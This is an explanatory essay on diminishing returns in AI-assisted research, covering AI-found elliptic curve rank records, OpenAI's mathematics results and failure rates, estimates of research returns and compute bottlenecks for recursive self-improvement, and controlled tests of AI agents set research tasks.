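An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Number theorists look for solutions in which x and y are both fractions. Some curves have infinitely many, and a curve's rank is the number of independent solutions you need to generate the rest. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Nobody knows whether there is a limit to how high the rank can be.

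In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 by choosing the right slice of a particular surface. Eighteen years later, he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* dates the next record, 30, to 20 August 2026 and credits it to Claude with Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell. They reached 31 three days later. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, by November searchers using AI had gone through about 10 billion billion candidates and found thousands of curves of rank 30 or 31 and three of rank at least 32.

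Epoch AI had put the problem on its list hoping that an AI solution would bring a useful new idea. That hasn't happened so far. All the new curves come from Elkies's technique, though Samuel Li, a chip engineer and amateur number theorist, has found several other surfaces that work as well as the original. Lewis Combes of the University of Sydney, who helped find one of the three best curves, told Quanta Magazine that after ranks 30 and 31 he half expected a new record every week from some unpublished general method. He now thinks the evidence suggests that nobody has such a method.

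This is much closer to what happened with oil. Using a better instrument, searchers went over known ground and quickly found what others had missed, and then the finds became scarce. Gaining three ranks in about three months is still remarkable after a gain of one in 18 years. But there are thousands of curves at ranks 30 and 31 and only three at 32, which suggests that more computing will soon stop being enough. Combes's colleague Blair Butler thinks mathematicians will need a new idea even to find out whether ranks have a limit.

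### Failures, duplicates and the supply of good problems

A list of solved problems, like a list of successful oil wells, leaves out the failed attempts. We need to count those as well to calculate the yield per unit of effort, but AI companies rarely report them.

OpenAI's October release is a partial exception. Counts of its size differ. *How OpenAI Beat Math* (Palazzolo) counts 722 papers, and Williams counts 706 significant results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) instead counts problems, and finds 372 out of the about 4,000 that OpenAI gave its model, or 9 percent. OpenAI classes 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6 percent of everything the model tried. Most of the rest of the 372 are special cases.

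Most results came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. If failed attempts cost about the same, each full solution cost 17 times as much counting the failures, or $1,700 to $17,000. That is still cheap for a problem that experts had left open. By contrast, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates that Navier–Stokes cost several million dollars.

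OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 percent. The drop to 9 percent may not indicate depletion, because the two figures may describe quite different sets of problems. Measuring depletion would require giving the same model one fixed list of problems and recording how quickly its successes became less frequent. First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, at least has a known number of problems. In its June round, the best model solved six or seven of ten, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

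The Navier–Stokes effort also included unsuccessful searches, the equivalent of dry wells in oil exploration. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens (the units of text that a model writes) across all the problems they attempted, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Much of the rest presumably went into Millennium problems that the agents did not solve, and OpenAI does not report how far they got.

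Terence Tao thinks this silence does real damage. Mathematicians used to judge a problem's promise partly by how hard it looked. In September he wrote that in many areas they can no longer tell which problems AI will solve easily, because the technology changes too fast and the companies don't disclose their failures or explain how they reached their successes. As a result, he argued, promising problems are now the scarce resource, and even a rumour that somebody is working on one can set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has matured. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, announced the day he wrote this, had begun with such a rumour.

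In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) reports that several colleagues have stopped discussing unfinished work for this reason. He also notes that different groups often solve the same problem. Three groups produced very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously, and an internal OpenAI model reproduced a counterexample that an Anthropic model had found. Such duplication lowers λ in the growth equation.

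The importance of the results is harder to measure than their number. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the October results worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics for researchers under 40, while many others are special cases that few people will read. OpenAI withdrew three papers after finding an error, though 42 percent of the results came with complete Lean proofs. Even a correct proof may teach people very little. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains either, according to Williams.

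### Is AI research like proving theorems?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, treats mathematics as a preview of the future of AI research. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. He says AI systems are good at mathematics because they are extremely persistent and can connect ideas from many fields, and that AI research needs the same qualities. He also thinks AI research has many easy discoveries left to make. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Following an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, Patel claims they could have invented it two years earlier.

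Part of his essay answers Toby Ord, who had argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that the most important mathematical work is asking good questions and opening new fields. More statements fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the unit-distance problem by working through them all, so somebody has to pick it out. Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this, and no good test or training signal for it.

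Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without any such ability. He also thinks AI companies need it less than mathematicians do. Testing many random conjectures has limited value for mathematicians because they want to understand, whereas a company will use a training recipe that works even if nobody understands it.

That is a fair answer about what companies want, but another point in Ord's essay matters more for the comparison with oil. He thinks that proving theorems within one field runs into diminishing returns fairly quickly. After a few decades mathematicians have proved many of the theorems that are both profound and approachable, and they need a new field to renew the supply, as oil companies need an untouched basin. Ord adds that the great extensions of geometry in the nineteenth century needed no advanced knowledge. Someone could have explained their key ideas to Euclid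 in an afternoon, yet nobody developed them for two thousand years. So an accessible idea can go undiscovered for a very long time, as Patel says of the transformer, and finding it may depend on a question that nobody has thought to ask.

Cindy Wu objected to Patel on X that most of the work in AI research lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text outside its training data or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images.

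Those measures are better than most sciences have, but they are not as good as a proof checker, because a better score is only a sign of a better model, while a proof that passes in Lean is the result itself. Drug companies have the same problem with laboratory tests that poorly predict how a drug will work in patients. Checking also takes more time and computing power. Mathematicians verified the Riemann proof in a day, but testing an idea for training a model may take a long training run on the same chips that the automated researchers run on. Controlled tests on machine-learning tasks can measure better than any theorem how much this slows AI down.

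If Patel is right about the low-hanging fruit, the first few doublings of AI efficiency could come quickly whether the returns parameter is 0.7 or 1.2. Later doublings would depend on that parameter, and on whether AI systems can open new areas of research as well as work through existing ones. The elliptic curve searchers still lack an idea that would open a new area. If the Riemann proof contains one, it would have to be found in 17 million lines of code.

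## Language-model algorithms: how fast returns to research fall

Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of transistor counts with the growth of research effort to measure how fast returns were falling in chip research. Several groups have made the same comparison for the software behind language models to estimate the returns parameter, r. Some estimates are above 1 and others below, largely because software progress and research effort are both hard to measure.

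### How to measure progress in algorithms

Algorithmic progress is improvement in AI that comes from better methods and data rather than more compute. Researchers usually measure it by picking a fixed test score and tracking how much compute developers need to reach it. If a score that took 27 units of compute takes one unit three years later, efficiency has tripled each year on average.

Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms could match GPT-2's skill at predicting text with 1/700 of the training time, an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year.

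This method works only for abilities that old models already had. For newer abilities, researchers estimate how much models improved in total, subtract the improvement that extra compute alone would have brought, and credit the rest to algorithms.

Estimates of how fast language-model algorithms gain efficiency vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used data from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a gain of roughly threefold a year for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its central estimate was that efficiency doubled every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, as Forethought notes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) merged many tests into one scale of ability and put the gain at about sixfold a year. *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (Ho, 2026)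 estimated tenfold a year for the whole development process, which includes the training that follows pre-training. Over five years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to 243-fold and a tenfold gain to 100,000-fold.

Subtraction works only if researchers know how much compute developers used, and Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain. Suppose that matching a new model with last year's methods would take 12 times as much compute as the developer used last year. If outsiders think the developer used four times as much as last year, they credit algorithms with a threefold gain, but if it actually used only twice as much, the gain was sixfold.

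Much of what is counted as algorithmic progress is better data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data accounted for more of the improvement in pre-training than model design did. Most of the gain came from better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering provides a one-time boost, whereas developers may be able to keep producing new data for the later stages of training. Some other sources of efficiency have a known limit. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double the model's speed.

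Other kinds of software have improved at very different rates. Forethought cites studies in which training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image-recognition systems and every 25 days for systems that play the video game Dota. In a survey of algorithms in general, close to half of the families had hardly improved in several decades, at least on large problems, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year.

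### From growth rates to r

In the growth equation, research effort speeds up progress and depletion slows it down. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the two effects must have cancelled out, and r (λ/β) equals the number of times efficiency doubled divided by the number of times research effort doubled. For example, if efficiency quadruples while effort doubles, r is 2.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compare this simple ratio with more elaborate statistical methods and apply them to cases ranging from the productivity of the whole economy to software. Cunningham and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that a fixed research effort would bring slower and slower progress in AI algorithms. That would mean β is above zero, as it is in farming and semiconductors, but r could still be 1 or higher. The simple ratio assumes that growth was steady. If progress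 was speeding up, research effort was growing faster than needed to offset depletion, and the ratio underestimates r.

Eth and Davidson, in work for Forethought, started from two estimates of efficiency. Training efficiency had doubled about every eight months, but this left out improvements made after pre-training. The cost of running a model of given ability had halved about every four months, but this included cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They chose a figure in between, six months, for both kinds of efficiency, which is a fourfold gain each year. They measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field, and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than that number. On their efficiency figure, r is above 1 if the number of researchers grew less than fourfold a year. Davidson and his colleagues use a central value of about 1.2, with a range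 from 0.4 to 3.6.

The headcount is the weakest part of this estimate, because AI researchers also had far more compute each year. If compute grew faster than staff, counting it would raise the estimated growth in research effort and so lower r. But the efficiency figure may also be too low. Eth and Davidson point out that some of the most useful advances, such as training a model to hold a helpful conversation, gave models new abilities instead of reducing the compute needed for old ones.

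Cunningham and colleagues count both staff and compute as research inputs. They assume that staff at leading companies and compute for experiments each grow roughly threefold a year, and they use the 2024 estimate that efficiency also grows threefold. Because inputs and efficiency grow at the same rate, r is 1. This result is fragile because the efficiency estimate covers 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures start in 2022, and other estimates of staff growth are as low as twofold. The calculation also leaves out the compute that companies use to run AI models as research assistants. At OpenAI, the share of research compute that went to AI coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026, so total research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year.

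The table shows the value of r for a range of assumptions.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if it triples | r if it grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The values range from 0.6 to 3.3, a spread almost as wide as Forethought's. The newer efficiency estimates put r above 1 even if research effort grows fivefold, but they cover recent years, when effort may have grown faster than that. Better data on companies' spending would narrow the range more than a better theory would.

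Luis Garicano and Alex Imas compared AI progress with research spending in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), as Smith (2026) recounts in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* They found that progress had accelerated, but each unit of it had cost more than the last. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

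If β is positive, each step costs more than the last, even when β is small enough for an explosion. Spending is also an awkward measure of effort in AI because chips get cheaper while salaries rise, and Cunningham and colleagues note that nobody has a suitable price index for AI research. Garicano and Imas therefore provide strong evidence that returns diminish, but much weaker evidence that they diminish fast enough to stop the loop.

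### Staff and compute grew together

An oil company that doubles both its geologists and its drilling rigs every year can't tell from its discoveries which it needed more of. AI companies' records have the same defect. If staff and compute both triple, total research effort triples whatever weight we give to each. So Cunningham and colleagues could calculate r without knowing the weights, but their calculation can't show how much of the progress came from the researchers.

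If the stock of chips is fixed, an intelligence explosion depends heavily on how much weight researchers have in research effort, relative to chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers, but it doesn't get more chips for their experiments. Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. If companies spend sensibly, researchers' weight in total research effort is also roughly a third. Doubling the researchers alone then multiplies research effort by the cube root of 2, or 1.26. An r of 1.2 for research effort as a whole therefore falls to 0.4 for researchers alone, and progress would speed up only if the overall r were above 3.

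Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. If every doubling of efficiency doubled both the number of researchers and the number of useful experiments, the full r of 1.2 would apply.

That depends on the size of the experiments. A method that halves the compute needed to match last year's model lets a company run twice as many tests on models of that size. But if ideas have to be tested on models near the frontier, and those models keep growing, each test may use as much compute as before. Whether r is effectively 0.4 or 1.2 could depend on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models.

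### The compute bottleneck

A fixed weight of one third assumes that researchers and compute can replace each other to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity is high, a company short of compute can make up for it with more thinking, for example by designing its experiments more carefully, but if it is close to zero, extra researchers barely help without more compute.

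If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is above 1, adding researchers can raise research effort without limit even if compute stays fixed, but if it is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling. The table shows how much total effort grows in a simple model where researchers and compute start with equal weight and only the number of researchers increases.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
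|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 1.98 times | 1.998 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | 266 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a company gets most of the possible benefit from the first tenfold increase in researchers, and even a million AI researchers would not double its original pace. But with an elasticity of 2, the thousandth copy of an AI researcher is still well worth running.

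In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute in AI research. They looked at how the amount of compute companies bought per researcher changed as the relative prices of the two shifted. If companies bought much more compute per researcher when compute became relatively cheaper, that would suggest the two substitute easily. One version of their model indicated that they do. A second version, which allowed for the possibility that experiments might have to grow along with the leading models, indicated the opposite.

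Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and say it is unclear how the need for experimental compute changes as training runs grow. They suggest that companies could settle the matter by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper way would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

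AI companies' spending on compute suggests that experiments matter. Only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to training that did not directly produce a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate similar shares for Chinese companies. But these shares don't show that the elasticity is below 1, because a company will buy a lot of an input that works well at the current price even if it could find a substitute.

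Compute may also limit how much a good algorithm helps once researchers have found it. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that pre-training had become about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some improvements help only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this limit with an extreme model in which ability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic quality, whichever is smaller, so better algorithms add nothing once their quality exceeds compute.

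Suppose algorithmic quality is 8 and compute is 4, which gives an ability of 4 × 4, or 16. Doubling algorithmic quality to 16 would leave ability at 16, while doubling compute to 8 instead would raise ability to 64. Someone who watched algorithms and compute improve together would credit the algorithms with much of the gain, but progress would stop once the supply of chips was fixed.

The pattern also has a less worrying explanation. Companies expected to have much more compute every year, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would look for methods that work without more chips. The historical data can't show how many such methods exist, because nobody has had much reason to search for them.

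### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

To estimate the strength of the whole loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by the strengths of the links from efficiency to ability and from ability to research effort. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is built on the work of Ho, Denain and colleagues. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, progress sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent, which means research effort must double whenever efficiency does. The simple version of the growth equation assumes this doubling.

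Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough comparison between this threshold and recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is lower still because the engineers overestimated the effect. But they expect the percentage to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

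The best-known sceptical estimate uses the same model. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, still expects AI to progress very quickly.

His range is easy to reproduce from the model's numbers, although other assumptions would also lead to it. Sixteen ECI points correspond to about 3.6 doublings of efficiency. If AI made researchers four times as productive, their productivity doubled twice, but if researchers make up a third of research effort, total effort rose by two-thirds of a doubling. Dividing 0.67 by 3.6 gives a loop strength of about 0.19, so the loop would have to be about 5 times stronger to reach the threshold of 1. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that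 AI had made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. With the twofold figure, the loop strength falls to about 0.09, and the loop would have to be almost 11 times stronger.

Changing the other inputs has an equally large effect.

| Gain in research productivity | Weight of researchers | r | Strength of the loop (threshold 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | one third | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| 4-fold | one third | 1.0 | 0.19 |
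| 4-fold | one third | 2.1 | 0.39 |
| 4-fold | all of research effort | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 4-fold | all of research effort | 1.6 | 0.92 |
| 4-fold | all of research effort | 2.1 | 1.18 |

The value of 2.1 for r comes from Ho's estimate that efficiency grew tenfold a year, combined with threefold growth in research effort. Only the last row crosses the threshold, and it combines the highest estimate of algorithmic progress with a productivity gain that is probably too high and the assumption that chips never limit research. So Naam is right that the loop probably wasn't self-sustaining over the period these figures cover, but his factor of 5 to 10 is much less certain.

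The result does not depend on the size of an ECI point, which is arbitrary. If Epoch AI doubled the number of points on its scale, each point would add half as much to research effort, but each doubling of efficiency would add twice as many points, so the two changes would cancel out. The choice of scale does matter for another of Naam's arguments, that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating, because the same record can look straight on one scale and curved on another, as with chess ratings. Garicano and Imas, who are also sceptical of an explosion, think that progress has accelerated.

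Even a steady record would be weak evidence against a self-sustaining loop. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder, and calls the result a reproduction number, as for an epidemic. When this number is above 1, each small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, but if it is only just above 1, growth is at first too slow to distinguish from ordinary progress. Fast progress could also be mistaken for a self-sustaining loop, because a company that adds a lot of money and chips can progress very fast with a reproduction number well below 1.

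Smith also lists Naam's arguments that each increase in AI ability should speed up research by less than the last, and that faster progress will require exponentially more money and compute. The second is true whether r is above or below 1, so it isn't evidence for either. The first would settle the question if it were true, because a loop that weakens with every round must eventually fall below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect each increase to speed up research by more than the last in the near term, because AI systems are taking over more of the research. Naam may still be right in the long run, since the share of its research that a company automates can't rise above 100%.

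### The time one round takes

The calculations so far assume that feedback is continuous, with each improvement immediately helping to find the next. But one round of AI development can take months. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to matter, but the ones in AI development may be long enough to change the kind of growth that is possible.

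An explosion in the strict mathematical sense, in which efficiency grows without limit by a fixed date, requires rounds of research whose length shrinks towards zero. Suppose each round takes three months, and the first doubles efficiency, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on. Efficiency rises by a factor of about 1,000 after one year and about 69 billion after two. This is faster than any exponential, but efficiency is still finite on every date because only four rounds fit into a year. Now suppose every round adds the same modest amount, but the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into two years, so efficiency grows without limit.

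Ord also shows that, even in a continuous model, growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, for example if researchers help one another slightly more as their number grows. This requires a narrow set of conditions when feedback is continuous, but it becomes one of the main possibilities once rounds of feedback have a minimum length. Forecasts that consider only growth that dies out or growth that becomes infinite therefore omit a large part of the range between them.

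Burtsev reaches a related limit. With a reproduction number of 1.5, extra research effort can make a small lead grow at most 1.5-fold per round, however many researchers a company adds. Over a year, the lead can grow up to 2.25-fold if a round takes six months, or about fivefold if it takes three. To go faster, the company has to shorten the round or strengthen the feedback. Forethought expects more efficient algorithms to give some help, because they can also shorten training runs.

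Burtsev's model also gives each research approach a limit, much as an oil basin holds a finite amount of oil. Research gets harder as it nears that limit, gradually at first and then very steeply. In his reference scenario, the difficulty has doubled by the time researchers are halfway to the limit, and at 80 percent it is five times its original level. If the strength of the feedback stays constant and the reproduction number starts at 2.5, it falls to 1.25 at the halfway point, drops below 1 after 60 percent, where progress stops sustaining itself, and reaches 0.5 at 80 percent. A new approach would move the limit further out, as offshore drilling did for oil. These scenarios are illustrations, and Burtsev doesn't estimate where AI research stands today.

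He adds that estimates for single companies leave out the improvements companies pass to each other. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, neither can sustain the loop alone. But if each also passes on improvements worth 0.4 to the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs, their combined number is 1.1. An industry can therefore cross the threshold of 1 before any company in it does.

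### Do breakthroughs use up the ideas around them?

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that depletion depends on where researchers choose to look as well as on the problem itself. Every estimate so far treats depletion as a property of the problem alone, as Thorstad does. The study covers 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025.

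The study measured how widely attention was spread by taking the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculating a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient had been flat for decades, through the rise of the web and the first successes of deep learning. After the transformer appeared in 2017, it rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 to over 55 percent in the same period. Across the whole record, researchers changed their main subfield about 919,000 times, and 54 percent of those moves were into AI. The typical mover was in mid-career and already fairly successful.

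Lu and colleagues then tracked individual ideas. They counted every noun in the abstracts as an idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers in two successive years, and stopped counting it after three years' absence. Each breakthrough brought a burst of new ideas and raised the number the field could keep in use. Later in each cycle, the number in use fell below that ceiling. The fall was modest after AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and severe after the transformer. In the current cycle, which began with large language models in 2022, the number in use has started to bend downwards before reaching its new ceiling, though Lu and colleagues say they need several more years of data to be sure of this. They found the same cycle in structural biology, after a new form of electron microscopy and after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts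 the shapes of proteins.

Nouns are a crude measure of ideas. A new name for an old method counts as the birth of an idea, and a method so standard that abstracts no longer mention it may count as a death. The papers also leave out research that the leading companies don't publish. The narrowing of attention hasn't stopped progress so far. AI still produces more new ideas than the rest of computer science, and the efficiency of language models has kept growing at least threefold a year.

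The steeper declines resemble those in an oil basin where drillers have a better instrument from the start. A large group of researchers can work through a good approach quickly without wasting effort. Lu and colleagues worry instead that the next breakthrough may need ideas that most researchers have abandoned. For decades, most of the field largely dismissed neural networks, the line of research that led to the transformer.

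If they are right, λ and β depend on how varied the researchers are, so an economist can't treat past estimates as fixed. If a company replaced its staff with a million copies of one model, its measured research effort would rise, but it might explore fewer directions than the people had unless it deliberately set the copies to work on different approaches.

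## AI agents given research tasks: what controlled tests found

Records of past algorithmic progress describe research that people mostly did themselves. In 2026, several groups tested what AI agents can discover by giving them research problems and comparing the results with human work. The agents beat experts at one kind of task and did badly at two others.

### Choosing the next experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tried to measure a researcher's judgment separately from programming skill. They wrote eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. In each run, a "researcher" proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. The researcher was either an AI model or one of 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each could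 use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours, spread over at most five days. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for that problem.

The main measure compares how much computing the model and the best expert need to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, at about one-thirtieth of an expert's cost. Results varied widely between problems, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 was probably more efficient than the best expert, but how much more is uncertain.

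Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But over the whole period, the quality of their final results relative to the expert's has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Diminishing returns within each run probably explain some of the gap. Suppose scores grow with the cube root of computing time. A model whose score is always 26 percent higher than the expert's would then reach the expert's final score in half the time, because 1.26 cubed is about 2. Once an expert's progress has nearly levelled off, a slightly better researcher can save a lot of computing time without discovering much more.

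The multiplier works like the search efficiency C in Arps and Roberts's oil model, where doubling C has the same effect as doubling the number of wells. If the multiplier carries over to large-scale research, better judgment could partly make up for a fixed supply of chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model, the estimated chance that better research judgment alone could produce a runaway rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation.

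### Inventing a method and answering an open question

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model after pre-training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI judged their methods against a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

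On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. It also slowed training, and with equal training time it achieved only 15 percent of the gain. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably read about the human method during training. Astra rebuilt part of it and got the highest score. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original, so the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea, not just finding one.

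The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded. A human team starting from nothing with the same chip time might also have failed. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same problem and budget and count their failures too.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the target score. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that works with tables of data could detect that the data had changed in character. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on AI models, plus chip time for experiments. An author of each original paper graded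 the agent's paper on a scale from 1 to 6. The grades were 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but within ten hours they had run small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and abandoned their most ambitious ideas. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for faults that the human graders later found too, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when it attempted one of the questions with different software.

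Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Their collaborators' predictions had been mixed, however. The median collaborator gave a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and most expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, but the agents did not.

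### Why the same models did well and badly

Differences between models don't explain these results. Opus 4.8, which failed on both NeurIPS questions, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, so it was nearly as efficient as the best human attempts. Fable 5 made no progress in Epoch AI's test but came first among 18 models in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model.

The tasks required different skills. In TasteVal, every experiment produces a score, so a researcher can make steady progress by trying sensible changes and keeping those that help. The NeurIPS questions had no such score, so the agents had to decide what would count as a fair test and whether a failed experiment was due to a bad idea or a flawed experiment.

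Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' TasteVal solutions by originality, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. About 1,600 more experiments from the best runs contained none either. But the human experts didn't invent anything new under these conditions. Of their solutions, 72 percent combined known parts, 20 percent tuned a known recipe and 8 percent modified one. TasteVal therefore doesn't show whether models are worse than people at invention, only that a model can outperform experts on problems of this kind without inventing anything.

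When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the human experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores. Still, the result is consistent with the NeurIPS test.

TasteVal doesn't test another research skill, choosing which question to study. Anthropic tested this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asking which proposal in each pair was better. Experienced researchers agreed with the reference answers an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

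These weaknesses matter less if AI companies make most of their progress by improving known methods against clear measures, since agents can already do much of that work. If progress depends instead on new methods and questions, the agents in these tests would mostly have sped up work in existing areas. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the research at leading companies is open-ended.

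### A creaming curve for one small model

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides something close to a creaming curve for AI research. Contestants change the training recipe of a small language model (124 million parameters) so that it reaches a fixed level of skill in as few training steps as possible.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) describes 153 runs in which agents worked on their own to reduce the number of steps needed to train a model to a set target. Each agent had eight chips, no internet access, and a starting recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. To claim an improvement, an agent had to train the model eight times and beat the target on average by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand claims.

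| Model | Steps saved in the first 24 hours | Steps saved in total | Length of run in days | Average saved per day after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 280 | 564 | 8.7 | 37 |
| Opus 5 | 245 | 370 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 (with Prime Intellect's own software) | 165 | 360 | 3.6 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 248 | 6.1 | 23 |
| Opus 4.8 | 110 | 272 | 3.0 | 81 |

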